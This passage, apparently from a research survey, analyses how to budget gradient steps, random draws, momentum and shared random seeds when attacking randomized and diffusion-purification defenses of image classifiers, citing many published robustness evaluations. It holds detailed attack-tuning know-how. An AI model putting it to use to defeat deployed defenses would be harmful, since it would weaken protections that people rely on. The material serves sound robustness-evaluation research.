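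The bound also applies to steps along the gradient itself, but most attacks with a per-pixel limit use only the gradient's sign. Sitawarin and colleagues found that using the sign made their attacks much stronger. A suitable step size also shrinks as the noise grows, but attackers often keep a default. Lee and Kim used a step size of 0.007 for 200 steps with 20 draws per step, and *MANI-Pure* (2025), a paper on another diffusion purifier, used the same step size for 10 steps with 10 draws per step.

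### One pixel under signed steps

Suppose the attack uses the sign of each pixel's estimated derivative. Suppose also that one pixel's mean derivative is a tenth of the standard deviation across draws, and that the noise is normally distributed. As calculated earlier, the sign is right 54% of the time with one draw, 67% with 20 and 84% with 100.

Let a step of size $\alpha$ move the pixel by $+\alpha$ when the sign is right and by $-\alpha$ when it is wrong. If the sign is right with probability $p$, the mean movement is $(2p-1)\alpha$ and its standard deviation is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\alpha$. Over $k$ independent steps, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is

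$$\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(2p-1)}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This signal-to-noise ratio is 0.36 for 20 one-draw steps and 0.37 for one step with 20 draws, so taking the sign 20 times instead of once barely lowers it. The difference grows with the number of draws, and at 100 the ratio is 0.80 for one-draw steps and 0.93 for a single step.

But the two attacks move the pixel by different amounts. Twenty one-draw steps of size $\alpha$ move it $1.6\alpha$ in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of $4.5\alpha$. One 20-draw step moves it $0.35\alpha$, with a standard deviation of $0.94\alpha$. If the attacker divides the size of the one-draw steps by $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, their mean becomes $0.36\alpha$ and their standard deviation $1.0\alpha$, nearly the same as for the 20-draw step. So an attacker who replaces $m$ draws with $m$ steps should divide the step size by roughly $\sqrt m$,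 at least while the signal is weak. If the derivative hardly varied between draws, the right divisor would be $m$.

The perturbation limit makes the step size more important. Suppose the limit is 8/255 and the pixel's mean derivative stays constant, so the best position is at the limit in the right direction. A noisy attack keeps knocking the pixel away from there. Its long-run average position follows from a random walk that stops at the two limits:

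| Draws per step | Step size | Average position, as a share of the limit | Gradient computations to drift 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/255 | 43% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.5/255 | 65% | 200 |
| 1 | 0.25/255 | 82% | 400 |
| 20 | 1/255 | 88% | 460 |

The last column is the distance divided by the average progress per computation, ignoring the limits. Large one-draw steps cover the distance fastest but leave the pixel less than halfway to its best position. One draw per step with a step size of 0.25/255 does almost as well as 20 draws at 1/255, with slightly less computation. Comparing one draw with 20 at the same step size therefore makes averaging look more necessary than it is.

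The example leaves out curvature. In a real attack, the derivative at one pixel changes as all the pixels move. This favors many small steps, because each step uses a gradient from the current image. The example also assumes symmetric noise. With skewed noise, the sign of the gradient can be wrong in most draws. Smaller steps can't correct this, so the attacker has to average the draws before taking the sign.

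### Attacks that worked with one draw per step

The broadest test of one-draw attacks is in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. In 2022 it took five published attacks that averaged over many draws and reran them with one draw per step. The success rate is the share of images on which the attack works, so higher means stronger:

| Defense | Original steps × draws | Original success | One-draw steps | One-draw success |
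|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detection | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Four of the five one-draw attacks used less computation than the originals. Against random resizing, 200 gradient computations were enough, where the original attack used 30,000. The original attacks on these defenses therefore used much more computation than necessary. The paper concludes that the defenses had too little randomness to stop ordinary PGD, because its successive steps already average over draws. The pruning result applies only to the weakened version of the pruning defense.

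Step size mattered in several of these tests. The random-cropping defense classifies 30 random patches of an image and takes a majority vote. The original attack averaged the loss over 30 patches, while the rerun used one patch per step and lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001.

For k-winners-take-all, where the draws are the attacker's own noisy copies of the image, the rerun reduced the step size from 0.01 to 0.1/255, a factor of about 25. The square-root rule from the pixel example would give a factor of 32 for 1,000 draws. In the paper's appendix, a plot of accuracy against the number of gradient computations for this defense shows almost the same curve for one-draw attacks with small steps and averaged attacks with large steps.

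The one-draw attack probably saves more evaluations on k-winners-take-all than the table shows, because the original attack increased its number of draws as it ran, and 1,000 is only the middle value. An image that went through all 100 steps of the original attack would have needed about 30 times as many evaluations as in the one-draw attack.

Only the last row compares equal budgets. The defense in that row adds Gaussian noise to an image and flags it as adversarial if its classification is suspiciously stable, so the attacker has to control how the image behaves under noise. The one-draw attack lost 3.9 points. But the researchers only halved its step size, from 0.2/255 to 0.1/255, and didn't tune it further. The square-root rule would have divided it by about 6, so some of the loss may come from the step size.

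The paper includes another equal-budget comparison, on a defense that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. Both attacks used 50 gradient computations per image, one taking 10 steps with 5 draws each and the other 50 steps with one draw each. On 1,000 ImageNet images, both succeeded 100% of the time when any wrong class counted and 99.0% of the time when the attack had to produce a chosen class.

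### Where averaging won at equal cost

The result differed for randomized smoothing, where 10 draws per step worked better than one. The paper tested this on ImageNet with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, far larger than the perturbation limit of 8/255. The attacker had to make the classifier output a chosen class and had 1,000 gradient computations per image. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of 10 draws, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw. With less noise, one-draw attacks did well if they ran for enough steps.

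Convergence theory predicts the opposite, that more noise should make the split matter less and should never favor averaging. The researchers tuned the step size separately for each combination but tried nothing below 0.5/255. They found that one-draw attacks worked best with small steps and averaged attacks with larger ones. In the pixel example, a one-draw attack with a step size of 0.5/255 still does considerably worse than a 20-draw attack, but a smaller step removes most of the difference. Part of the 5.5-point gap may therefore come from not trying smaller steps. The test can't separate this from effects that smaller steps wouldn't fix, such as skewed noise.

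According to the paper, targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen class, benefit more from averaging than untargeted ones because their stricter goal makes a precise gradient more useful. An evaluator who finds that one draw is enough for an untargeted attack may still need more for a targeted one.

### Draws and steps against random transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues varied both quantities in their attacks on a defense with 14 random image transformations. Their results let an attacker who already uses 200 steps and 10 draws ask where the next doubling of computation should go. The first three columns of numbers give robust accuracy after 200 steps. The last two give the change from doubling the draws from 10 to 20, and the average change per doubling as the steps rise from 200 to 800 with 10 draws:

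| Objective | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws | Doubling draws | Doubling steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Mean probability | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| Margin on mean logits | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% | −4.1 | −3.9 |
| Margin with skip gradient method | 66.9% | 62.6% | 59.6% | −3.0 | −6.0 |

For the margin, draws and steps helped about equally. With the skip gradient method, doubling the steps helped twice as much as doubling the draws. Results varied by about a point between runs, so this difference is probably real, but the difference for mean probability may be noise.

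Shorter attacks gained even more from extra steps. Between 50 and 200 steps, each doubling lowered robust accuracy by 7.3 points for the margin and 8.2 for the margin with the skip gradient method. An attacker with 50 steps should therefore add steps before draws, unless spare hardware can run the extra draws in almost no additional time.

The mean-loss attack got no stronger with more draws. Noise alone can't easily explain this, since an average of 20 independent gradients has a quarter of the variance of an average of 5. More steps didn't help much either. The cause may be the objective itself or the reshuffled transformation order, which only this attack used. An evaluator who tested only the mean loss would have seen robust accuracy level off near 75% and might have concluded that the attack had converged. Other attacks on the same defense reduced robust accuracy far below that level.

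Sitawarin and colleagues report that even their strongest attack, which also used momentum, needed more than a thousand steps before robust accuracy began to level off. They say that 10 steps of PGD usually come close to the best known attack on ordinary deterministic networks.

### Purification

Averaging gradients over several draws per step made attacks on diffusion purifiers much stronger. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacked four purifiers on CIFAR-10 with exact gradients, 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Going from one draw per step to ten lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 56.0%. The other three purifiers lost 12 to 13 points each. With 1,024 test images, drops this large are far beyond sampling error.

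But the ten-draw attack also computed 200 gradients per image, ten times as many as the one-draw attack. The result shows that 20 one-draw steps are too few, but not whether 200 one-draw steps would have done as well as 20 ten-draw steps. Both attacks also used a step size of 2/255, which by the reasoning above suits ten draws better than one.

Liu and colleagues also ran a larger attack, with 200 steps and 20 draws, which took 20 times the computation. It lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy further, from 56.0% to 48.9%. Both steps and draws increased, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 7-point drop. In a separate test that changed only the number of draws, robust accuracy fell more and more slowly as they added draws.

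The larger attack mattered more on ImageNet. Against a purifier, with perturbations limited to 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 46.9% with 20 steps and 10 draws to 35.3% with 200 steps and 20 draws. The larger attack took about seven days to run on 1,024 images using eight high-end GPUs.

DiffPure's developers reported in 2022 that robust accuracy stopped falling at 5 draws per step for perturbations with a per-pixel limit. They still used 20 because an attack that distorts the image's geometry needed that many. They computed gradients with the adjoint method, which later tests found to be badly inaccurate for this defense. *NADD* (2026), a paper on a related purifier, repeats the warning that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy. Averaging more draws doesn't remove bias, so the early plateau may come from the inaccurate gradients and doesn't show that 5 draws are enough with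 exact gradients.

A comparison of budgets supports this explanation. The 2022 attack used 100 steps with 20 draws and left DiffPure at 70.6% accuracy. Liu and colleagues reduced that to 56.0% with exact gradients and at most a tenth as many computations. The two tests also used different attack software, so the gradients may not account for the whole gap. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* listed DiffPure's attack budget as a warning sign in 2022, but the team lacked the compute to run a larger attack. Attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took them several hours on one GPU.

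Budgets still differ widely between papers. Lee and Kim used 200 steps and 20 draws on 512 CIFAR-10 images in 2023, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses the same budget with exact gradients. *MANI-Pure* uses 100 gradient computations per image, compared with 4,000 in that budget. *TARO* uses 50 steps and 15 draws for its BPDA attack. For audio, *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses 20 steps and 8 draws with BPDA and describes this as a compromise between compute and attack strength.

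Given the results of Liu and colleagues, robust accuracy measured with only 100 or 200 gradient computations is probably several points too high. The error may be greatest for large images, because evaluators reduce computation most on them. For example, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* uses 20 draws throughout but cuts the number of steps from 200 on CIFAR-10 to 20 on ImageNet, where the larger attack of Liu and colleagues made the greater difference.

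### Changing the number of draws during the attack

An attacker can vary the number of draws between steps. A rough direction is enough to make progress while the perturbation is far from the best one. Precision matters more near the end, when noise keeps moving pixels away from good positions. In the pixel example, one-draw steps of 1/255 cover the distance with less than a quarter of the computation that 20-draw steps need, but they end up much farther from the limit. Starting with one draw and adding more later gives both the fast start and the better final position.

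The original attack on k-winners-take-all increased the number of draws as it ran and succeeded on every image. The one-draw rerun came within 1.6 points of that result, so the increase may have contributed little. Neither test compared a growing number of draws with a constant number at equal compute.

Shrinking the step size over time has much the same effect as adding draws per step. An attacker with spare GPU capacity should add draws, because they run in parallel and don't lengthen the attack. Otherwise, the attacker can keep one or a few draws per step and reduce the step size instead.

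A short trial on a few dozen images can help an attacker choose the split for a new defense. With a budget of 1,000 gradient computations per image, the attacker might compare 1,000 steps with one draw each, 200 steps with 5 draws each, and 50 steps with 20 draws each. The step size needs to be tuned separately for each split, and the values tried for the one-draw attack should include some well below 1/255. Robust accuracy is too coarse to separate similar attacks on so few images, so it is better to compare the average loss or margin of the final adversarial images over many fresh draws.

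## Momentum as averaging over past steps

Plain PGD uses each gradient for one step and then discards it. Momentum combines each new gradient with the old ones, whose weights shrink at every step. This averages over more random draws without computing extra gradients. But the older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the image and may no longer point in the right direction for the current one.

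### Effective draws and gradient age

Let $g_t$ be the gradient estimate at step $t$, from one draw or from an average of $n$ draws. The attacker keeps a running total $v_t$, called the velocity, and steps along its sign:

$$v_t = m\,v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the momentum constant, a number between 0 and 1. Substituting the formula for $v$ into itself gives

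$$v_t = g_t + m\,g_{t-1} + m^2 g_{t-2} + \dots,$$

so a gradient that is $j$ steps old has weight $m^j$. In a long attack, the weights add up to $1/(1-m)$ and their squares to $1/(1-m^2)$. The formula for the effective number of draws under unequal weights then gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1/(1-m)^2}{1/(1-m^2)} = \frac{1+m}{1-m}.$$

If each step already averages $n$ draws, the effective number is $n$ times as large. The average age of the gradients, counting the newest as 0, is

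$$(1-m)\sum_{j\ge 0} j\,m^j = \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

The effective number is therefore 1 plus twice the mean age, and the attacker can't increase one without the other. Early in an attack there are few old gradients to average, so the effective number after $t$ steps is smaller by a factor of $(1-m^t)/(1+m^t)$:

| $m$ | Effective draws after 10 steps | After 50 steps | In a long attack | Mean age in a long attack |
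|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 | 1 step |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 19 | 9 steps |
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 199 | 99 steps |

In a 50-step attack, a constant of 0.99 is thus almost the same as a plain average of every gradient so far.

### How step size turns age into bias

If the image stood still, old gradients would be as good as new ones. But with signed steps of size $\alpha$, a pixel can move up to $j\alpha$ in $j$ steps. On average, the gradients in the velocity come from images that differ from the current one by up to

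$$\frac{\alpha\,m}{1-m}$$

per pixel. If the objective's gradient changes in proportion to this distance, the bias is proportional to it too. Halving the step size halves the bias and leaves the effective number of draws unchanged. With $m = 0.9$ and steps of 2/255, which Du and colleagues used in their PGD attack on purifiers, the distance could in principle be 18/255. That is more than the full width of the allowed range, 16/255. The real distance is usually smaller, because noisy steps partly cancel.

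*signSGD* is a useful guide to what this bias does to an attack. In *signSGD* (2018), the guaranteed progress of a signed step depends on the chance that each coordinate's sign is wrong, weighted by the size of its derivative. Take a pixel whose derivative is now 1, with a standard deviation of 10 across draws, and suppose the derivative has been rising steadily. The table gives the chance that the velocity has the right sign, with one draw per step and normally distributed noise:

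| $m$ | Derivative constant | Rising by 0.01 per step | Rising by 0.05 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 65% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 51% | 0% |

The largest momentum constant works best when the derivative is steady and worst when it changes. Dividing the step size by five would move the attacker from the last column to the middle one, and an even smaller step size would make $m = 0.99$ useful again. The attacker therefore has to tune the momentum constant and the step size together.

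### More speed, but also more wandering

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024), a theoretical study of neural-network training, found that more noise slows the convergence of signed steps but not of ordinary gradient steps. This suggests that averaging matters more for PGD attacks that use signed steps than for those that use ordinary ones.

However, momentum helps partly by making the attack move faster. If we ignore the perturbation limit, 100 one-draw signed steps without momentum move the pixel above, with its constant derivative, $8\alpha$ in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of $10\alpha$. Once momentum with $m = 0.9$ has built up, the average movement over 100 steps rises to $34\alpha$, but the standard deviation rises to about $33\alpha$, because an unlucky draw now affects the sign for many steps. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation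 improves only from 0.8 to about 1.0. A larger step size would also have increased both the average and the standard deviation.

Larger constants have a different benefit. With $m = 0.99$, the sign is right 92% of the time, so the pixel reaches the correct end of its allowed range and mostly stays there. Without momentum, every draw with the wrong sign moves the pixel back by a full step. This benefit requires a long attack and a derivative that changes slowly.

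### Taking the sign before or after accumulating

Dong and colleagues introduced the momentum attack in 2017. They divide each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values, because its size varies a lot between steps, then add it to the velocity and take the sign of the result. Ten-step attacks fooled the attacked ImageNet network every time, with or without momentum. On a second network that the attack hadn't used, momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%. Both networks were deterministic, so this gain didn't come from averaging out a defense's randomness.

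The attack of Sitawarin and colleagues takes the sign first. At each step, it averages the draws, takes the sign of that average, and adds the result to the velocity:

$$v_t = m\,v_{t-1} + \mathrm{sign}(g_t), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi(x^t + \gamma\,v_t).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size, and the image moves by the velocity itself. If a pixel's sign stays the same from step to step, its velocity grows toward $1/(1-m)$, which is 10 for $m = 0.9$. If the sign alternates, the velocity stays small. In Dong and colleagues' version, every pixel moves by the full $\alpha$ at every step, even when its velocity is close to zero.

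Taking the sign first discards the size of each derivative, which is harmful when the noise is skewed. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) shows that a single sign is right at least half the time if the noise is symmetric with one peak. It also gives a two-peaked example in which the sign is wrong 90% of the time.

In the earlier example of a derivative that is usually −1 but sometimes +11, accumulating signs that each come from a single draw makes the attack more likely to move in the wrong direction. If the attacker accumulates the raw derivatives and takes the sign afterwards, the direction is right about 54% of the time with $m = 0.9$ and 78% with $m = 0.99$. Sitawarin and colleagues reduce the problem with accumulating signs by averaging ten draws before taking each sign.

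Recent theory also supports taking the sign last. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) proves that signed steps with momentum converge without large batches or symmetric noise, at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ steps. At that rate, halving the error bound takes 16 times as many steps. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves convergence for the sign of the velocity even when a few gradients are extremely large. Both papers concern general optimization, and neither tests an attack on a stochastic classifier.

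### Aggregated momentum

Sitawarin and colleagues found that the success of ordinary momentum depended heavily on the constant, and that the best value changed with the dataset and with the transformations the defense used. They therefore adopted aggregated momentum, a method from neural-network training that keeps several velocities with different constants and moves the image by their average:

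$$v_b \leftarrow m_b\,v_b + \mathrm{sign}(g_t), \qquad x \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x + \frac{\gamma}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b\Big).$$

All $B$ velocities use the same gradient, so the extra ones take no gradient computations and only a little memory.

Suppose the constants are 0, 0.9 and 0.99, and a pixel's derivative changes sign after a long steady stretch. The velocity with constant 0 reverses at once, the one with 0.9 after 7 steps and the one with 0.99 after 69. The two faster velocities start to slow the pixel's movement before the slowest one reverses, which limits overshooting. The slowest velocity averages over many draws, which helps on pixels with a weak but steady derivative. With all three, the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which memory length suits the defense.

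In their experiments, each added velocity strengthened the attack, up to four, and more made no difference. They used six. After only a few tries, they found that a wide range of values for $B$ did better than a single velocity with a carefully tuned constant.

### What momentum contributed to the 2022 attack

Sitawarin and colleagues combined aggregated momentum with the logit margin and the skip gradient method in their full attack. They tested it on the Imagenette defense used in the earlier comparisons. That defense classified 89.0% of images correctly without an attack.

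| Attack | Order of transformations within a step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss (baseline) | Reshuffled for each draw | 70.8% |
| Mean loss | Fixed | 51.4% |
| Margin and skip gradients, no momentum | Fixed | 51% |
| Mean loss with aggregated momentum | Fixed | 23% |
| All three | Fixed | 6.3% |

Aggregated momentum alone lowers robust accuracy by about 28 points compared with the fixed-order attack in the second row. The drop is 48 points from the paper's 70.8% baseline, but only that baseline reshuffled the transformations for each draw. Compared with the fixed-order attack, the margin and skip gradients lower accuracy by almost nothing without momentum, but by another 17 points when added to it. This comparison is rough because the paper doesn't report how many steps the fixed-order attack took. Still, momentum made the largest difference of the three, lowering robust accuracy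 by about 45 points when added to the other two.

The mean-loss attack with aggregated momentum also took much longer to reach its final result than the full attack. The full attack's gain over the baseline was far smaller on CIFAR-10 than on Imagenette, with robust accuracy of 33.8% under the baseline and 29.9% under the full attack. The baseline was already fairly strong on CIFAR-10, so an attacker can't use the Imagenette result to predict how much momentum will help against another defense.

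### When momentum made the attack weaker

The same paper contains a result that seems to contradict this. When the researchers added Dong and colleagues' standard momentum to the margin attack, it helped in short attacks and hurt in long ones. Robust accuracy with 10 draws per step was:

| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| Margin with standard momentum | 78.5% | 72.7% | 65.3% |

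The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but a second set of tests gives some evidence about the cause. With 200 steps, going from 5 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 8.2 points without momentum but by only 1.4 points with it (from 72.5% to 71.1%). If noise had been the main obstacle for the attack with momentum, four times as many draws should have helped it more. The cause is more likely to be old gradients or overshooting, which extra draws don't fix.

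How the two versions use the sign may also matter. Standard momentum moves every pixel by a full step at every iteration, so pixels move quickly but can't settle. In the aggregated version, a pixel slows down when its recent signs disagree. A third possible explanation is a badly chosen constant, since the paper reports that results are very sensitive to it. All three explanations are guesses, because no test varied these factors separately.

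*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea that signed attacks fail to settle. They point out that a signed step of size $\alpha$ is the same as an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha/|g|$ on each coordinate, so the implied step size grows as the gradient shrinks near an optimum, when it should shrink. When they made attacks on one network and tried them on another, the success rate of signed steps without momentum fell from 37.1% with 2 steps to 15.5% with 20. Success also fell with more steps when they used standard momentum.

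They replace the sign with a separate, non-increasing step size for each coordinate, and prove that the attack then comes within $O(1/\sqrt{T})$ of the best objective value. The proof assumes a concave objective and applies to the average of the images from all steps, not to the last one. It also assumes that the momentum coefficient decays toward zero, so it doesn't show that constant momentum helps. The success rates could also be falling because longer attacks fit the first network too closely.

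Tao and colleagues mention several variants of the momentum attack, including one with "variance tuning", which is meant to stabilize the direction further. Researchers developed these variants to transfer attacks between fixed networks, so it is uncertain how well they would work against a random defense.

### Momentum Iterative Method over Expectation

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) combined momentum with EOT in an attack called the Momentum Iterative Method over Expectation (MIME). At each step, the attack averages the gradient over several draws and adds this average to the velocity. The standard settings were 10 steps, 10 draws per step and a momentum constant of 0.5.

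They tested it on two randomized defenses for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031. One was the original BaRT, including its transformations without derivatives. The other, Trash is Treasure, uses two networks. It runs an adversarial attack of its own against one network and gives the altered image to the other to classify. Robust accuracy was:

| Defense | No attack | APGD | Momentum, one draw | MIME, 10 draws | MIME, 50 draws |
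|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT, 1 transformation | 98.4% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| BaRT, 5 transformations | 95.3% | 47.7% | 39.5% | 15.5% | 8.2% |
| BaRT, 10 transformations | 92.5% | 70.8% | 59.5% | 43.2% | 23.2% |
| Trash is Treasure, large networks | 90.1% | 68.2% | 52% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Trash is Treasure, VGG and ResNet | 76.6% | 40.7% | 58.9% | 24.9% | 23.3% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. MIME was much stronger than both alternatives on four of the five defenses, and Rathbun and colleagues say it was the first white-box attack to succeed more than 70% of the time against Trash is Treasure.

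The table shows mainly that more draws help. It includes no attack that uses 10 or 50 draws without momentum, so it can't separate the effect of momentum from that of extra draws. Momentum seems to have contributed less, because a constant of 0.5 at most triples the effective number of draws, whereas EOT multiplied it by 10 or 50. On BaRT with ten transformations, going from 10 to 50 draws took off another 20 points, so momentum had not removed the need for explicit averaging.

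The paper's formula for MIME also differentiates the loss with respect to the transformed image, not the original. If taken literally, the formula is BPDA with the identity function replacing the transformation in the backward pass, and neither momentum nor extra draws would reduce the bias in its gradient estimate. An attack with more accurate derivatives might have done even better.

### Momentum against purification

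No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the effect of momentum alone on attacks against purification defenses. Du and colleagues made the closest comparison in their May 2026 paper, running their exact-gradient attack on three purifiers with both ordinary PGD and APGD, using 20 draws per step. At 8/255, robust accuracy with the two differed by at most one percentage point on each purifier.

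APGD uses a little momentum: each move is normally three quarters new step and one quarter previous move. This is like a momentum constant of 0.25, which gives only about 1.7 times as many effective draws. APGD also changes its step size during the attack, and Du and colleagues kept the highest-loss image from APGD but the last image from PGD. The similar results for APGD and PGD are therefore weak evidence about constants of 0.9 or more, particularly for an attack that uses few draws.

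Such attacks are still in use. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a November 2026 paper on protecting AI agents that view web pages, attacked its random defenses with two draws per step. It used signed PGD without momentum and halved the step size after 40 steps. Against a defense that adds Gaussian noise, this attack lowered accuracy to 12.1%, compared with 39.6% under an attacker who didn't know the defense.

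Momentum could save the most compute when an attack needs exact gradients through a long purifier. In a long attack, two draws per step with $m = 0.9$ give 38 effective draws, nearly twice as many as EOT-20, with a tenth of the gradient computations. Whether the attack would be as strong depends on how fast the purifier's gradient changes as the image moves, which nobody appears to have measured. An evaluator could compare the two attacks on a few dozen images, tuning each attack's step size separately.

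## Reusing random draws across samples and steps

Momentum reuses old gradients. An attacker who runs a private copy of the defense can also reuse random draws, by saving the noise or the random seed and running the defense again with the same values. The defense still makes new draws when it classifies the finished image, so the perturbation has to work on draws the attacker never used.

An attacker can treat the draws in four ways:

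- Take fresh draws at every step, as most of the attacks described so far do.
- Take one set of draws before the first step and keep it for the whole attack. The optimization literature calls this sample average approximation.
- Run two inputs on the same draws in order to compare them. These are common random numbers.
- Fix one part of the randomness, such as the order of the transformations, and redraw the rest.

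One attack can mix these, for instance by taking fresh draws for its gradients and common random numbers for comparing losses.

### Sharing helps differences and hurts averages

Let $A$ and $B$ be the losses of two images, each computed on one random draw, and let $a$ and $b$ be their deviations from their means. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathbb{E}[(a-b)^2] = \mathbb{E}[a^2] + \mathbb{E}[b^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[ab] = \mathrm{Var}\,A + \mathrm{Var}\,B - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

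The covariance between the two losses is zero with separate draws. It is usually positive with a shared draw, because a draw that raises the loss of one image tends to raise the loss of a similar image too. *Sparse mean localization by information theory* (2017) points out that a positive covariance isn't guaranteed. If draws that raise one loss tend to lower the other, sharing them makes the difference between the losses noisier.

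Suppose the two expected losses differ by 0.1, each loss has a standard deviation of 1 across draws, and the attacker wants the difference to be two standard errors. With $n$ separate draws per image, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the attacker needs 800 draws per image. If using the same draws for both images gives their losses a correlation of 0.95, the standard error is $\sqrt{2(1-0.95)/n}$, and 40 shared draws are enough.

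For an average, the covariance has the opposite effect:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{A+B}{2}\Big) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,A + \mathrm{Var}\,B + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{4}.$$

So an attacker should share draws when comparing two images, but keep them independent when averaging gradients.

Sharing random draws saves more runs when the two inputs are similar. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports 38-fold and 3-fold reductions in the number of runs when comparing health programs in a simulated population. The correlation in maternal deaths was lower when the program reached 90% of women, because that coverage changes the outcome more. Successive images in an attack differ very little, which should favor sharing random draws between them.

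Measurements on a diffusion purifier are also encouraging. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei found that the purifier's noise caused about 170 times as much variance in its output as small changes to the input did. When different perturbed versions of an image were purified with the same noise, the directions in which they moved had a correlation of 0.93. With different noise, the correlation was only 0.22, even for one unchanged image. Sharing the noise therefore removes most of the variation between two purified images. However, an attack compares losses, and the paper doesn't report how correlated those are.

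### Step-size rules and the choice of the best image

Some attacks adjust their step size by checking whether the loss is still rising. For example, one of APGD's rules halves the step size when fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss. Suppose every step raises the expected loss by 0.1, and the attack estimates the loss by averaging 20 draws, each with noise of standard deviation 1. With separate draws at each step, the estimate rises in only 62% of steps, so the rule would tend to halve the step size unnecessarily. With shared draws whose noise has a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive steps, the estimate rises in 92% of steps.

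These comparisons should use different draws from those used to compute the gradient. A step follows the gradient computed on particular draws, so it usually raises the loss more on those draws than on others. The attacker can set aside 20 draws for scoring. Each step then takes only 20 extra forward passes, because the attacker already has the previous image's score on those draws. Scoring needs no backward passes.

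Many attacks also return the image with the highest loss instead of the last one, which makes sense for a deterministic network. SecML-Torch's tutorial on k-winners-take-all compares the library's own PGD, which keeps the best image, with another library's PGD, which keeps the last. SecML-Torch's attack left three of five images correctly classified, and the other library's left all five.

On a stochastic classifier, the highest score may be partly luck. Suppose an attack produces 100 images with the same expected loss and scores each on 20 fresh draws with unit noise. The highest score is then about 0.56 above the true loss on average, so a lucky image can beat one that is several tenths better. If all 100 images share the same 20 draws and their losses have a correlation of 0.95, most of the noise shifts every score equally and doesn't affect the ranking. The remaining noise raises the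 highest score by only about 0.13 on average. The top-scoring image may still suit those 20 draws unusually well, so its final score should come from new ones.

Resetting the random seed before each run is the simplest way to share draws, but it can fail. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains the problem for simulations that take all their random numbers from one generator. The same seed gives the same sequence, but if one run uses an extra number early on, every later event gets a different number than it does in the other run. The paper's solution is to generate each number from a hash that identifies the event it belongs to.

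A diffusion purifier with a fixed number of steps uses the same amount of noise for every image, so resetting the seed should usually work. Resetting can fail if the attack removes finished images from a batch, since the remaining images may then receive different parts of the noise. Saving the noise separately for each image avoids this.

### Finite differences

Sharing matters most for finite differences, which divide a small difference in loss by a small distance. If the loss has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker uses separate draws at $x+h$ and $x-h$, the slope estimate has variance

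$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{(2h)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2h^2}.$$

If both loss evaluations use the same random draw, and the loss is smooth for each draw, the difference in loss shrinks along with $h$. The variance of the gradient estimate then approaches the variance of the slope computed from a single draw, rather than growing without bound as $h$ shrinks.

Jin, Gao and Lam (2026), in *A Min-Max Gradient Search Method for Constrained Simulation Optimization*, use this to optimize systems that they can only simulate, such as queues. They run the simulation with the same random inputs at a point and at a random nearby point. They prove that the estimate has bias at most proportional to the distance between the points and bounded variance, so they can make the distance very small. *Convergence Rates of Finite Difference Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (2015) also found that common random numbers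 speed up convergence by reducing the variance of the difference.

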